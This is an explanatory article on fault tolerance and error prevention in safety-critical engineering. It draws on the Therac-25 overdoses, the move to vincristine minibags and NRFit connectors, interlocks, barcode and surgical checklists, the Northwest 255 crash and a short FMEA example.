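# Fault tolerance and error prevention in safety-critical engineering: single points of failure and self-test design

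## Faults, errors and failures, and two ways to deal with them

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems that can kill or injure people when they go wrong, such as aircraft, medical machines and chemical plants. Over a long enough service life, someone will press the wrong key or a part will break. Engineers have two broad ways to keep this from becoming a disaster. Error prevention aims to stop mistakes and breakages from happening. Fault tolerance assumes that some will happen anyway and enables the system to detect them, limit their effects and report them before anyone gets hurt.

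Two related radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, illustrate the difference well because they shared a software defect. The defect blew fuses on the older Therac-20, but it killed two patients in Texas who were treated with the newer Therac-25.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a medical linear accelerator that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) offered from late 1982, treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, scanning magnets spread a weak beam to a safe concentration, and the beam entered the patient directly. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and greatly weakened them. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The basic hazard of the design was that the strong beam could fire with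 the turntable in the wrong position.

The Therac-20 guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action unless a specified condition is met. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and gave much of its job to software, as Leveson and Turner recount in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later version of the account, notes that no authority officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced events together from lawsuits and regulators' files, and some details remain uncertain.

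On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator was preparing a man's ninth treatment, an absorbed dose of 180 rads from an electron beam to his upper back. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. AECL had added that shortcut after operators complained that data entry took too long. The screen showed the parameters as "verified" and then "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

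After a moment the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", the category for low-priority problems. A sheet on the side of the machine described the code as a "dose input 2" error, and nothing else at the hospital explained it. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. The operator was used to the machine stopping often and harmlessly, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and it stopped again with the same message. She could not see or hear the patient because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him. Later simulations gave a possible dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across.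 He died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction, so it went back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The patient died on 1 May. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will, which depended on how fast the operator made the edit. Leveson and Turner credit their effort with much of what is known about the cause.

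Once an operator had entered a mode and an energy, one part of the program loaded the matching beam settings and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout, but it cleared the flag that enabled this check after the first of several delays, and so missed any change made in the remaining seconds. Another part of the program, running concurrently, read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to match. An operator who corrected the mode during those seconds could therefore leave the turntable set for electrons and the beam set for X-rays, and the software appears to have contained no check for the mismatch. The display showed a low dose because the concentrated beam saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, and saturated chambers read low.

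AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. This was pure error prevention, and it addressed only one route to the accident. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 by another route. A set-up routine added one to a one-byte variable on each pass, and the program checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. One byte can hold at most 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose. Disabling the cursor key could not have prevented this overdose. According to an AECL manager, it would have been prevented by the wider hardware and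 software changes planned after Tyler, which nobody had yet installed.

### The same defect behind an interlock

After the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated whether the Therac-20 there had the same problem. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software routines in the Therac-25. A school for radiation therapists used the Chicago machine, and whenever a new class began, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. New students edit prescriptions in ways that experienced operators don't. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced them to the same bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

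The two machines had the same software defect, but only one had independent hardware between the defect and the patient. This is close to a controlled experiment, although the machines also differed in other ways. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because its safety depends on the system around it. The case is untypical because, according to Leveson, most accidents that involve software come from flawed requirements and not from coding errors like these. An interlock that monitors the beam works the same way whether the fault is in the requirements or the code.

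### Fault, error, failure

The standard vocabulary for such events comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which grew out of a committee effort begun in 1980. They work backwards from what the user sees:

- A *failure* is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
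- A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

A fault can lie dormant for years until an input activates it and produces an error. The error may then spread from one component to the next until it affects the service the system delivers, though many errors never get that far. When a component fails, its failure counts as a fault in the larger system and can start the same sequence there.

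In Tyler the fault was the timing defect in the code. As far as anyone knows, it had stayed dormant while the hospital treated more than 500 patients. The quick correction from "x" to "e" activated it. The error was the mismatch between the turntable, which was in one mode, and the beam settings, which were in the other. The failure occurred when the beam reached the patient. On the Therac-20 the same fault became active, but the protective circuits prevented a failure by keeping the beam off.

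Strictly speaking, the Therac-20 also failed, since it could not treat patients with a blown fuse, but its hardware had turned a catastrophic failure into a minor one. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if, to an acceptable extent, all its failures are minor. Most fault tolerance in safety engineering is of this kind. It stops the service to avoid harm, by putting the machine in a safe state such as "beam off". An aircraft in flight cannot easily reach such a state, which is one reason its designers need other methods.

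The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault means that someone has to decide where to stop tracing causes back, and different people stop in different places. One investigator could name the misplaced instruction as the fault, another the missing check for a mismatch, and another the decision to leave out the interlocks. Leveson and Turner regard "human error" as nearly useless as a finding, because the label fits almost every factor in an accident, including a designer's failure to provide enough backup.

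"Error" also causes confusion between disciplines, because Avižienis and colleagues use it for a state of a system, while psychologists and human-factors specialists use it for something a person does. Darby (2013), in *Error Tolerance, Error Containment*, reviews guidance from Australia's aviation regulator that defines error tolerance as a system's ability to function "even after an error has occurred", where the error is a pilot's or a mechanic's. An engineer would call the same property tolerance of a human-made fault. From here on, *error* means only the wrong state inside a system. A wrong action, by a person or by an automated controller, is a *mistake*, and it counts as a fault that enters the system. The exception is the set phrase *error prevention*, which covers any design or procedure that stops a mistake or another fault from occurring. By this usage, the Tyler operator's mistake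 was entering the "x". Correcting it was the right thing to do, but the correction triggered the accident.

### Four means, and two attitudes

Avižienis and colleagues sort the methods of dependable engineering into four groups. *Fault prevention* keeps faults from arising or entering the system, for example through design rules and stricter programming languages. *Fault tolerance* prevents failures when faults are present. *Fault removal* reduces the number and severity of faults through testing, inspection and repair. *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults there are, how many more will occur and their likely consequences.

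The Therac-25 was weak on all four. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. A 1983 safety analysis left programming faults out of its calculations on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. AECL had also removed most of the hardware that could have tolerated a software fault.

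Avižienis and colleagues group prevention and removal under fault avoidance, the attempt to build a system without faults. They group tolerance and forecasting under fault acceptance, or "how to live with systems that are subject to faults". They argue that no system can rely on any one of the four activities alone, because people carry out all of them imperfectly. Tolerance mechanisms can contain faults too, so they need the same scrutiny as the rest of the system.

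The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved from avoidance to acceptance during the Therac-25 affair. After the second Yakima accident, one of its directors wrote that the agency could not possibly find all the ways in which the software might fail. The final repairs included a circuit that shut the beam down after a single abnormally high pulse, independently of the software, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. Ed Miller of the FDA then wrote, in a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote, that nobody could be certain all the software problems had been found, but that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Fault tolerance is appealing in practice because this protection does not depend on finding every fault.

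Human-factors research makes much the same division for human error. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, a report for NASA on airline cockpits, separates preventing error from managing it. Management includes prevention, but also any means of keeping a mistake from affecting what the system does, such as displays that make a wrong entry obvious. Cockpit warning systems mostly serve this second purpose, because they act after the original mistake to stop it from becoming an accident. Wiener still puts good design first. Designing equipment properly for its users is expensive, but the manufacturer pays for it only once, whereas poor design adds to an airline's training and operating costs every day.

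Wiener pictures the defences against a mistake as a series of imperfect filters, each of which may stop it or let it pass. The picture came out of testimony on Northwest Flight 255, which took off from Detroit in August 1987 without its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, extended. The plane reached about 40 feet, struck a light pole and crashed onto a freeway. Wiener listed six lines of defence for a case like this:

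1. The responsible crew member follows normal procedure and stays vigilant.
2. Another crew member notices that something is abnormal.
3. Secondary cues, such as an unusual sound or vibration, reveal it.
4. A warning device goes off.
5. Someone outside the cockpit notices, for instance an air traffic controller.
6. A machine acts on its own, as some aircraft do to avoid a stall.

Wiener does not claim that the order is universal, and some lines are missing for some mistakes. On Flight 255 the crew missed the configuration, and the take-off warning, which should have sounded at line four, did not sound for unknown reasons.

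Adding more filters of the same sort does not always help much. Ground crews once secured the control surfaces of parked aircraft with wooden wedges, and pilots sometimes tried to take off with the wedges in place. Airlines and manufacturers responded with long red ribbons on the wedges and two checklist items, one of which had the pilot move the controls through their full travel. Aircraft still took off with locked controls. All three measures depended on somebody looking, or carrying out a check, at the right moment.

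### When a mistake ends in a warning

Ideally, a mistake would produce nothing worse than a warning. For that to happen, something has to detect the mistake or the error it causes, the system has to contain the effects, and the warning has to reach a person or mechanism able to respond while there is still enough time to do so.

In Tyler, the machine detected the abnormal dose but not the mismatch that caused it. Nothing contained the effects, because the shut-off needed three consecutive high readings and took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose. The operator received a message, but it had a low priority, an unexplained number and a dose reading that indicated an underdose. She had also learned to discount such messages. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose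 was virtually impossible.

No one could have reacted in time to prevent the first dose. The machine then stopped, and it delivered the second dose only because a pause let the operator resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in the original design. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make malfunctions of this kind suspend treatment, which would have forced a complete reset, but AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

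The Therac-20 did far better on detection, containment and time, but not much better on reporting errors. A blown fuse shows that something is wrong, but not what. The trips had occurred since the Chicago centre acquired its machine, yet nobody there connected them with the software until after the deaths in Texas. The patients were safe throughout, but the fault remained. Avižienis and colleagues describe a related danger in systems that silently compensate for errors, where the compensation can hide a gradual loss of the protection it depends on.

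### Failure rates and independence

The value of a defence depends on how often it fails. A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. A valve with a constant rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour fails on average once in 100,000 hours. The chance that it fails within a given period is roughly the rate times the length of the period, as long as the result is small. Over 1,000 hours, the chance is about 1 percent.

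Several defences in series look very powerful on paper, because their probabilities multiply. Suppose one interlock misses one dangerous event in 1,000, and a second interlock also misses one in 1,000. Together they should miss one in a million. But this holds only if the two are *independent*, meaning that the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. The rule that always holds is

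$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where the last term is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. If the two interlocks share a power supply or a piece of software, and B fails in one of every ten cases in which A does, the pair misses one event in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than the simple product, although each interlock on its own is as good as before.

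AECL's figures show the effect of overlooking that last term. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable, though it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that its analysis indicated an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner guess that the number came from combining the failure probability of a microswitch, typically around $10^{-5}$, with the failure probabilities of the other interlocks. The calculation left out the software, which both moved the turntable and checked its position. The 1983 analysis had also assigned a probability of $10^{-11}$ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and $4 \times 10^{-9}$ to the selection of a wrong mode, without justifying either figure.

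Such numbers affect what people do. In December 1985 a woman at the Yakima hospital developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment. The staff considered the slotted trays that shape the beam, her chemotherapy, and the wires in her heating pad, which they X-rayed. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the added safety devices and AECL's claim that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude kept them from believing it was an overdose. They put the injury down to "cause unknown" and learned what had happened only after the second overdose there, a year later.

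Leveson concludes from cases like this that engineers should give up probabilistic risk assessment where software is involved. Leveson's model is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. It had not lost a submarine in the 54 years since its founding in 1963, compared with an average of one every three years before. Many engineers reply that they cannot make decisions without such estimates. The submarine record doesn't settle the dispute, because the programme made many changes and the effect of excluding predicted probabilities can't be separated from the rest. The Therac-25 supports a narrower conclusion. AECL's result would have been wrong however accurately it had measured the microswitch, because it multiplied probabilities as if the defences were independent, when several of them relied on the same program.

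## Designs that make a mistake impossible or less likely

AECL told hospitals to tape over the Therac-25's cursor key. This was crude, but once the tape was on, the operator didn't have to remember anything. Safety engineers usually prefer the preventive measures that depend least on somebody paying attention at the right moment. *Evidence-Based Error Analysis* (Hooey, Aurisicchio and colleagues, 2014) uses a related ranking from nuclear plants, in which designers first try to eliminate the mistake, then to make it rarer, then to help people detect it and recover from it, and finally to limit its consequences. The table divides the preventive end of that ranking more finely, starting with the measures that need the least attention.

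| Measure | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the hazard | The dangerous substance, energy or option is absent | Someone brings it back, or the substitute has a hazard of its own |
| Incompatible shapes | Parts that must not join cannot join | Adapters, leftover old stock, the wrong contents in the right part |
| Interlocks | A device blocks the action until a condition holds | Bypasses, spare keys, a broken sensor |
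| Forced order of steps | Each step releases the means of doing the next | A way around the sequence, or steps that merge into one habit |
| Automatic checks | A machine compares an action with a rule or record and warns of a mismatch | Overrides, loss of power, anything the rule or record leaves out |
| Checklists | People compare the system with a written list | Distraction, answers from memory, box-ticking |
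| Training | Practice makes the right action likely | Fatigue, rare situations, misplaced habit |

The order is based on reasoning about attention, not on trials that compared all seven on one task. A special connector prevents no mistakes if the hospital has run out of it, while a checklist that a team takes seriously may prevent many.

### Vincristine: labels, bags and connectors

Vincristine is a cancer drug meant to be injected into a vein. If someone injects it intrathecally, into the fluid around the spinal cord, it destroys the nervous system outward from the injection site and causes a painful paralysis that spreads up the body. The Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, reports in its bulletin *Eliminating vincristine administration events* (2017) that this error is nearly always fatal. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) knows of more than 140 deaths from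 it.

It is easy to inject vincristine into the spine by mistake. Many patients who need vincristine also need drugs that do go into the spine, such as methotrexate, and those come in syringes. Vincristine often came in a syringe too. Both syringes ended in a Luer connector, the tapered fitting common to most medical tubing, so either would fit the spinal needle.

Warning labels tell staff about the danger but leave the mistake physically possible. Pharmacies dispense vincristine with an explicit warning that it is lethal by the spinal route, but the Joint Commission points out that the label doesn't always go with the drug when staff transfer it to another syringe. Pharmacies may also put the syringe in a labelled outer wrap, but a helper can remove the wrap before the doctor sees it, according to Relias Media's *Joint Commission issues alert on vincristine administration*. Patients continued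 to die from spinal injections while the labels were in use, although no one can count how many such injections the labels prevented.

Since 2001, ISMP has instead promoted diluting vincristine in a minibag, a small infusion bag of about 25 millilitres for a child or 50 for an adult. That is too much liquid to inject into the spine, and a bag is awkward to use for a spinal injection. More importantly, the doctor about to give a spinal injection no longer has a syringe of vincristine within reach. The tubing from the bag can still end in a Luer connector, so the mistake remains physically possible, but it would take some effort.

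ISMP knows of no wrong-route case with a minibag. This is not a controlled comparison, since hospitals report such mistakes unevenly and many of the deaths probably date from years when few hospitals used bags. Still, hospitals have had many opportunities to make the mistake with a bag. In a 2015 international survey of oncology pharmacists that the Joint Commission cites, 77 percent of centres dispensed vincristine in minibags, and 31 percent used syringes for at least some doses. The centres that kept syringes mostly said that a syringe is faster and that a slow infusion might let the drug leak out of the vein and damage the tissue around it. Such leaks turned out to be very rare. Though simple, the switch to minibags took twenty years. In 2020 the FDA removed the instructions for syringes from the drug's labelling, and by 2021, 94 percent of US hospitals in an ISMP survey reported full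 compliance.

Minibags solve the problem only for vincristine and closely related drugs. A literature review covering 1999 to 2019 found 133 cases in which staff had confused spinal, epidural or nerve-block lines with intravenous ones, with 26 deaths. HSE's *Implementation of NRFit™* (2025), an alert from Ireland's public health service, cites that review in arguing for a more general remedy. The ISO 80369 series of standards gives each kind of medical tubing its own connector, such as ENFit for feeding tubes and NRFit for spinal and epidural lines. The NRFit connector is a fifth smaller in diameter than a Luer connector, so an intravenous syringe will not attach to an NRFit spinal needle. Incompatible fittings protect against misconnections by patients as well as staff. *Inadvertent Epidural and Intravenous Line Swap*, a case report, describes a man on an ordinary ward who interfered with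 his own lines during the hours of least supervision. It recommends different fittings because some patients cannot learn to leave the lines alone.

Most of the evidence on NRFit's effect comes from judging which past incidents it would have prevented. Safer Care Victoria's *Preventing neuraxial drug errors* quotes an unpublished analysis of Australian and New Zealand reports, which estimated that NRFit would have prevented 80 percent of the incidents. The HSE found that it might have prevented 7 of 20 Irish incidents. The two results probably differ less than they appear to, because the Irish figure covers any drug connected to the wrong access, not only spinal and epidural cases.

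A connector also can't detect which drug is in the syringe. Doctors have injected tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding, into the spine after mistaking its vial for one of local anaesthetic. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* recommends NRFit but warns that it may not prevent this error, since someone can draw the wrong drug into the right syringe.

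Adapters defeat the connector more directly, by making the two shapes compatible again. ASRA, an American society of anaesthetists, expected in *What Is ISO 80369-6:2016?* (2018) that nobody would manufacture one between Luer and NRFit. But such an adapter has legitimate uses. To treat a leak of spinal fluid, for instance, a doctor may draw blood from a patient's vein and inject it near the spine with the same syringe, and designers have proposed an adapter for such cases. For feeding tubes, ECRI, a US safety organisation, accepted in 2017 that hospitals would need a universal adapter during the changeover.

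Exemptions also keep the old parts in use. NHS England's *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) gave hospitals until 31 January 2025 to switch. That day, NHS England allowed them to declare compliance while using Luer equipment wherever no suitable NRFit product existed. One exemption covers caudal anaesthesia, an epidural injection at the base of the spine that about 20,000 British children receive each year, according to APAGBI's *The use of NRFit™ needles for caudal anaesthesia*. Another exception is anaesthesia for eye surgery. There is no evidence that new connectors would prevent any of its usual complications, according to the *NRFit FAQ* from SALG, a British anaesthesia safety group. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they mean some hospitals will stock two families of connector for years.

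One obstacle to safer connectors is that many clinicians don't know about them. ISMP's *Survey Results Reveal Tubing Misconnections Are Common and Underreported* covers 261 clinicians, mostly American, who answered in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 percent did not know what NRFit was, and the first American hospital to convert to it did so only in July 2024. Almost half of the respondents knew of a misconnection or near miss in their organisation. That share is probably too high for hospitals in general, because ISMP worked with the connector makers' trade association and people who knew of an incident may have been more likely to respond. ISMP's *Take Action to Prevent Tubing Misconnections* reports that even hospitals committed to ENFit syringes don't use them consistently, because the syringes are not always available. Some people who depend on feeding tubes opposed ENfit. KFF Health News'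 *Promising Greater Safety, A Tiny Widget Creates Chaos For Tube Feeders* reports concern that it makes small doses of medicine less accurate, which the trade association disputed by pointing to a smooth changeover in Britain.

For vincristine alone, the minibag has the better record and needs no new equipment, but connectors cover far more drugs. A hospital can use both, and few single causes would make both fail.

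### Interlocks, padlocks and keys

Interlocks suit mistakes in which someone does a permissible thing at the wrong time. One example dealt with aircraft control locks, which pilots kept leaving in place despite ribbons and checklists. As aircraft grew, designers replaced the wooden wedges with an internal lock that the crew worked from the cockpit, but crews could still begin a take-off with the controls locked. On the Convair 240 and its successors, designed in the late 1940s, the lock's handle sat just ahead of the throttles and carried a small triangular block. When the lock was on, the block kept the throttles from moving far enough forward for take-off, so a pilot who forgot the lock found out while the aircraft was still standing on the runway. Wiener admires the device as simple, reliable and economical.

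Factories have a similar problem when someone restarts a machine while a colleague is working inside it. A 1989 rule from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a procedure called lockout. Workers shut the machine down, turn off every switch or valve that supplies it with energy, and padlock each one in the off position. They then release any energy still stored in springs, pressurised pipes, capacitors or raised parts, and try to start the machine to confirm that it won't run. Each worker fits a personal lock and keeps the key, so the energy supply stays locked off until the last person has finished and removed their lock.

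Once fitted, a lockout padlock keeps a machine's power off without anyone's attention, but workers sometimes skip it for jobs that seem too short to justify it, or overlook a second power supply. Some employers use warning tags instead of locks, but a tag, like a label on a syringe, works only if people read and heed it. OSHA has estimated that compliance with its lockout standard prevents about 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year, though this is a projection and not a comparison of accident counts before and after the standard.

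Trapped-key interlocks remove the option of skipping the step. A typical system has one key and two locks, one on the power switch and one on the gate of the machine's enclosure:

1. While the power is on, the switch lock holds the key. The worker has to turn the power off to take it out.
2. The same key opens the gate, and the gate lock then holds it for as long as the gate is open.
3. With the key stuck in the gate, nobody can turn the power back on.
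4. Closing and locking the gate frees the key, and the worker carries it back to the switch.

The locks mechanically enforce the order of the steps and need no wiring between them. Where several sources feed one machine, an exchange box releases the gate key only after it has received a key from every source. In the basic version, a colleague could close the gate on someone inside and restart the machine. Designers prevent this with a second key that the worker takes into the enclosure and without which the gate will not lock. A machine that keeps spinning after the power goes off also needs a timer that delays the release of the key. People usually defeat the system with a duplicate key, which a maintenance department may cut for convenience after losing the original, but some climb the fence instead.

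Guarded switches in cockpits are a milder version of forced order. The pilot has to lift a hinged cover, or pull the switch out against a spring, before moving it. This keeps a stray elbow from moving the switch and gives the pilot a moment to notice a slip. It doesn't help a pilot who believes this is the right switch, and with practice the two movements can become a single automatic one. The guard can also be missing. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that some Boeing 737s had fuel control switches with the locking feature disengaged.

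A control makes mistakes more likely when its functions are not separated enough. In an incident report that Wiener reprints, a captain on approach to Atlanta pressed a knob slightly while turning it to set a heading. This selected a different autopilot mode, and the aircraft drifted towards the approach path of the parallel runway before either pilot or the controller noticed.

### Barcode checks on medication

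With barcode checking, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package of medicine, and a computer compares both with the doctor's order. If the drug, dose, patient or time does not match, the computer displays a warning. The nurse can usually override the warning, so the system is a check rather than an interlock.

The best-known evaluation is Poon and colleagues' *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010). As a large teaching hospital in Boston introduced the system, observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on wards with and without it. Mistakes other than wrong timing occurred in 11.5 percent of doses without barcodes and 6.8 percent with them, a relative reduction of 41 percent. Mistakes with the potential to harm the patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent. Mistakes in copying out orders, which had affected 6.1 percent of orders, disappeared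 because the new system made copying unnecessary, an example of removing the hazard in the table's terms. The study was not randomised, covered a single hospital and measured potential rather than actual harm.

The mistakes that remained partly reflect how people use scanners. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) had already identified 15 kinds of workaround in five American hospitals. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorframes and their own belts so that they could scan without going to the bed. The paper traced the workarounds to 31 causes, most of them mundane, such as smudged codes, dead batteries, poor wireless coverage, and wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed. *Association between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors* (van der Veen et al., 2018) reports on 5,793 doses observed in four Dutch hospitals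 that used barcodes. Nurses worked around the system for 63 percent of the doses, and the odds of a mistake were about three times as high when they did. Workarounds may not have caused all of that difference, since a busy shift can lead to both workarounds and mistakes.

Adoption of barcode checks is also uneven. In a survey that ISMP (2024) reports, only 35 percent of hospitals had fully adopted them in surgical and obstetric areas, where spinal injections often take place, and another 47 percent had done so in part. Respondents blamed the limits of their record systems and reluctance among anaesthesia staff. A scan would not reliably have saved the vincristine patients anyway, because the drug, dose and patient could all be correct and a scan does not check where the drug is injected.

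### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as those of the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics and the sponge count. Others require team members to talk to each other, including one in which they introduce themselves by name.

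*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a one-page checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5 percent of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8 percent of the 3,955 studied afterwards, and complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Many governments made the checklist compulsory. However, the study had no control group, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant only at the four sites in poorer countries.

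Ontario's mandate provided a much larger test. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths.

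The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in his editorial *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that surgical teams in Ontario had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but ticking the boxes is quick, while getting a team to stop and talk takes months of local work. Three months may also have been too short, and many of the operations were minor, with little risk to reduce.

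Later studies mostly fit Leape's explanation. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, which guards against coincidental trends better than a simple before-and-after comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, which could have been chance. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, followed 14 hospitals that completed a long coaching programme. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4 to 2.8 percent over three years at these hospitals, while they rose slightly in the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme were probably better managed already, so the checklist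 may not explain all of the difference. Most likely, the checklist helps when teams carry it out properly, and a mandate by itself mainly gets the forms completed.

### Northwest 255: a missed checklist and a silent warning

Airline crews have used checklists for far longer than surgeons, but they too sometimes fail to complete them. In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the two pilots of Northwest Flight 255 came to take off from Detroit with the flaps and slats retracted.

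At Northwest, the first officer extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi and did not have to tell the captain. On this evening, he was listening to a recorded airport bulletin at that moment. He then checked whether the aircraft was light enough for the runway, because the controllers had changed to a shorter one. By the time he finished, the aircraft was well past the point where he normally extended the flaps. The NTSB could not establish why he never extended them, but suggested that he may have assumed he already had, because first officers did it so routinely at that point. The captain had no reason to think the flaps were not extended.

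Neither pilot called for the taxi checklist, whose first item required both to confirm the flaps and slats aloud. At the start of the take-off run, the automatic throttle would not engage because a setting on the same checklist was wrong. This was another hint that they had missed the checklist, but they corrected the setting and kept going. The crash killed 156 people, two of them on the ground. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have cleared the light pole by 500 feet with the slats alone extended.

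The aircraft had an automatic warning for this mistake. If a pilot advanced the throttles for take-off with the flaps or slats in the wrong position, a horn was supposed to sound and a voice to name the problem, but the cockpit recording contains neither. Investigators worked out why from the stall warnings on the recording. The aircraft had two, on separate power supplies, and when both worked, their voices overlapped slightly. Only one voice was recorded, and the silent stall warning shared its power supply with the take-off warning. That supply had lost its input power, most probably at a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. The NTSB could not determine whether someone had pulled the breaker to silence a nuisance alarm, it had tripped unnoticed, or it had looked closed without conducting. The first officer's check of the breaker panels before departure had taken about two seconds.

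The warning unit monitored itself and could turn on a "fail" light in the cockpit, but the monitoring covered only about 80 percent of its internal components and did not treat a loss of incoming power as a fault. The designers had meant the light to show mechanics when the unit needed replacing. The manufacturer's safety analysis wrongly stated that the light would come on if the power was lost, and the FAA approved it. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved a correct version too, because the warning was "a non-essential system" and pilots had other ways to check the aircraft. The main one was the checklist, but it cannot substitute for the warning, which matters only on flights where the crew has already overlooked the flaps. A mechanical block on the throttles, like the Convair's, would have worked without electricity or an attentive crew, although a block that jammed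 could endanger a flight.

Two weeks after the crash, the manufacturer advised airlines to test the warning before every departure, and according to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents* the FAA later required this. The NTSB supported the change but noted that such a test cannot reveal a loss of power that happens after it is done. It therefore recommended that the fail light come on whenever the unit lost power. It also asked for research into how to present checklists so that crews complete them. The new test added to crews' work before departure, and Wiener warns that lengthening a checklist can make crews less likely to complete it properly. On 31 August 1988, Delta Flight 1141 crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth. Its crew had not extended the flaps and slats, and its take-off warning had not sounded.

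## How single points of failure are found and ruled out

A *single point of failure* is one part or action whose failure alone is enough to cause an accident. The loss of one power supply on Northwest Flight 255 was less dangerous, because the plane would not have crashed unless the crew had also failed to set the flaps and slats. Engineers search for single points of failure both forward, from each part to the effects of its failure, and backward, from the accident to its possible causes.

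### Starting from the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, then works out how each failure would affect the whole system.

Take a storage tank that a pump fills through an inlet valve. A gauge measures the level, and a controller closes the valve when the tank is full. As a backup, a separate switch near the top of the tank detects a dangerously high level and closes the same valve through a relay. A short FMEA would look like this:

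| Failure | What happens during filling | Overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks at a low reading | The controller leaves the valve open, and the high-level switch closes it | No |
| Controller freezes with the valve open | The high-level switch closes the valve | No |
| High-level switch or relay fails | The controller closes the valve at the normal level, and nobody notices the fault | No |
| Inlet valve sticks open | Both signals reach the valve, but it does not move | Yes |

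The valve is a single point of failure. The tank also overflows if the gauge and the switch both fail, but the table does not show this because an FMEA normally covers failures one at a time.

The method also depends on a complete list of failure modes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of airliner systems, notes that analysts typically identify only the dominant ones. They might overlook an intermittent short circuit that also stops the monitor from detecting it. Modern microchips make an exhaustive part-by-part list impractical, so engineers often analyse functions instead. They can make up for the lost detail by assuming that every failure mode has the dangerous effect they are checking for.

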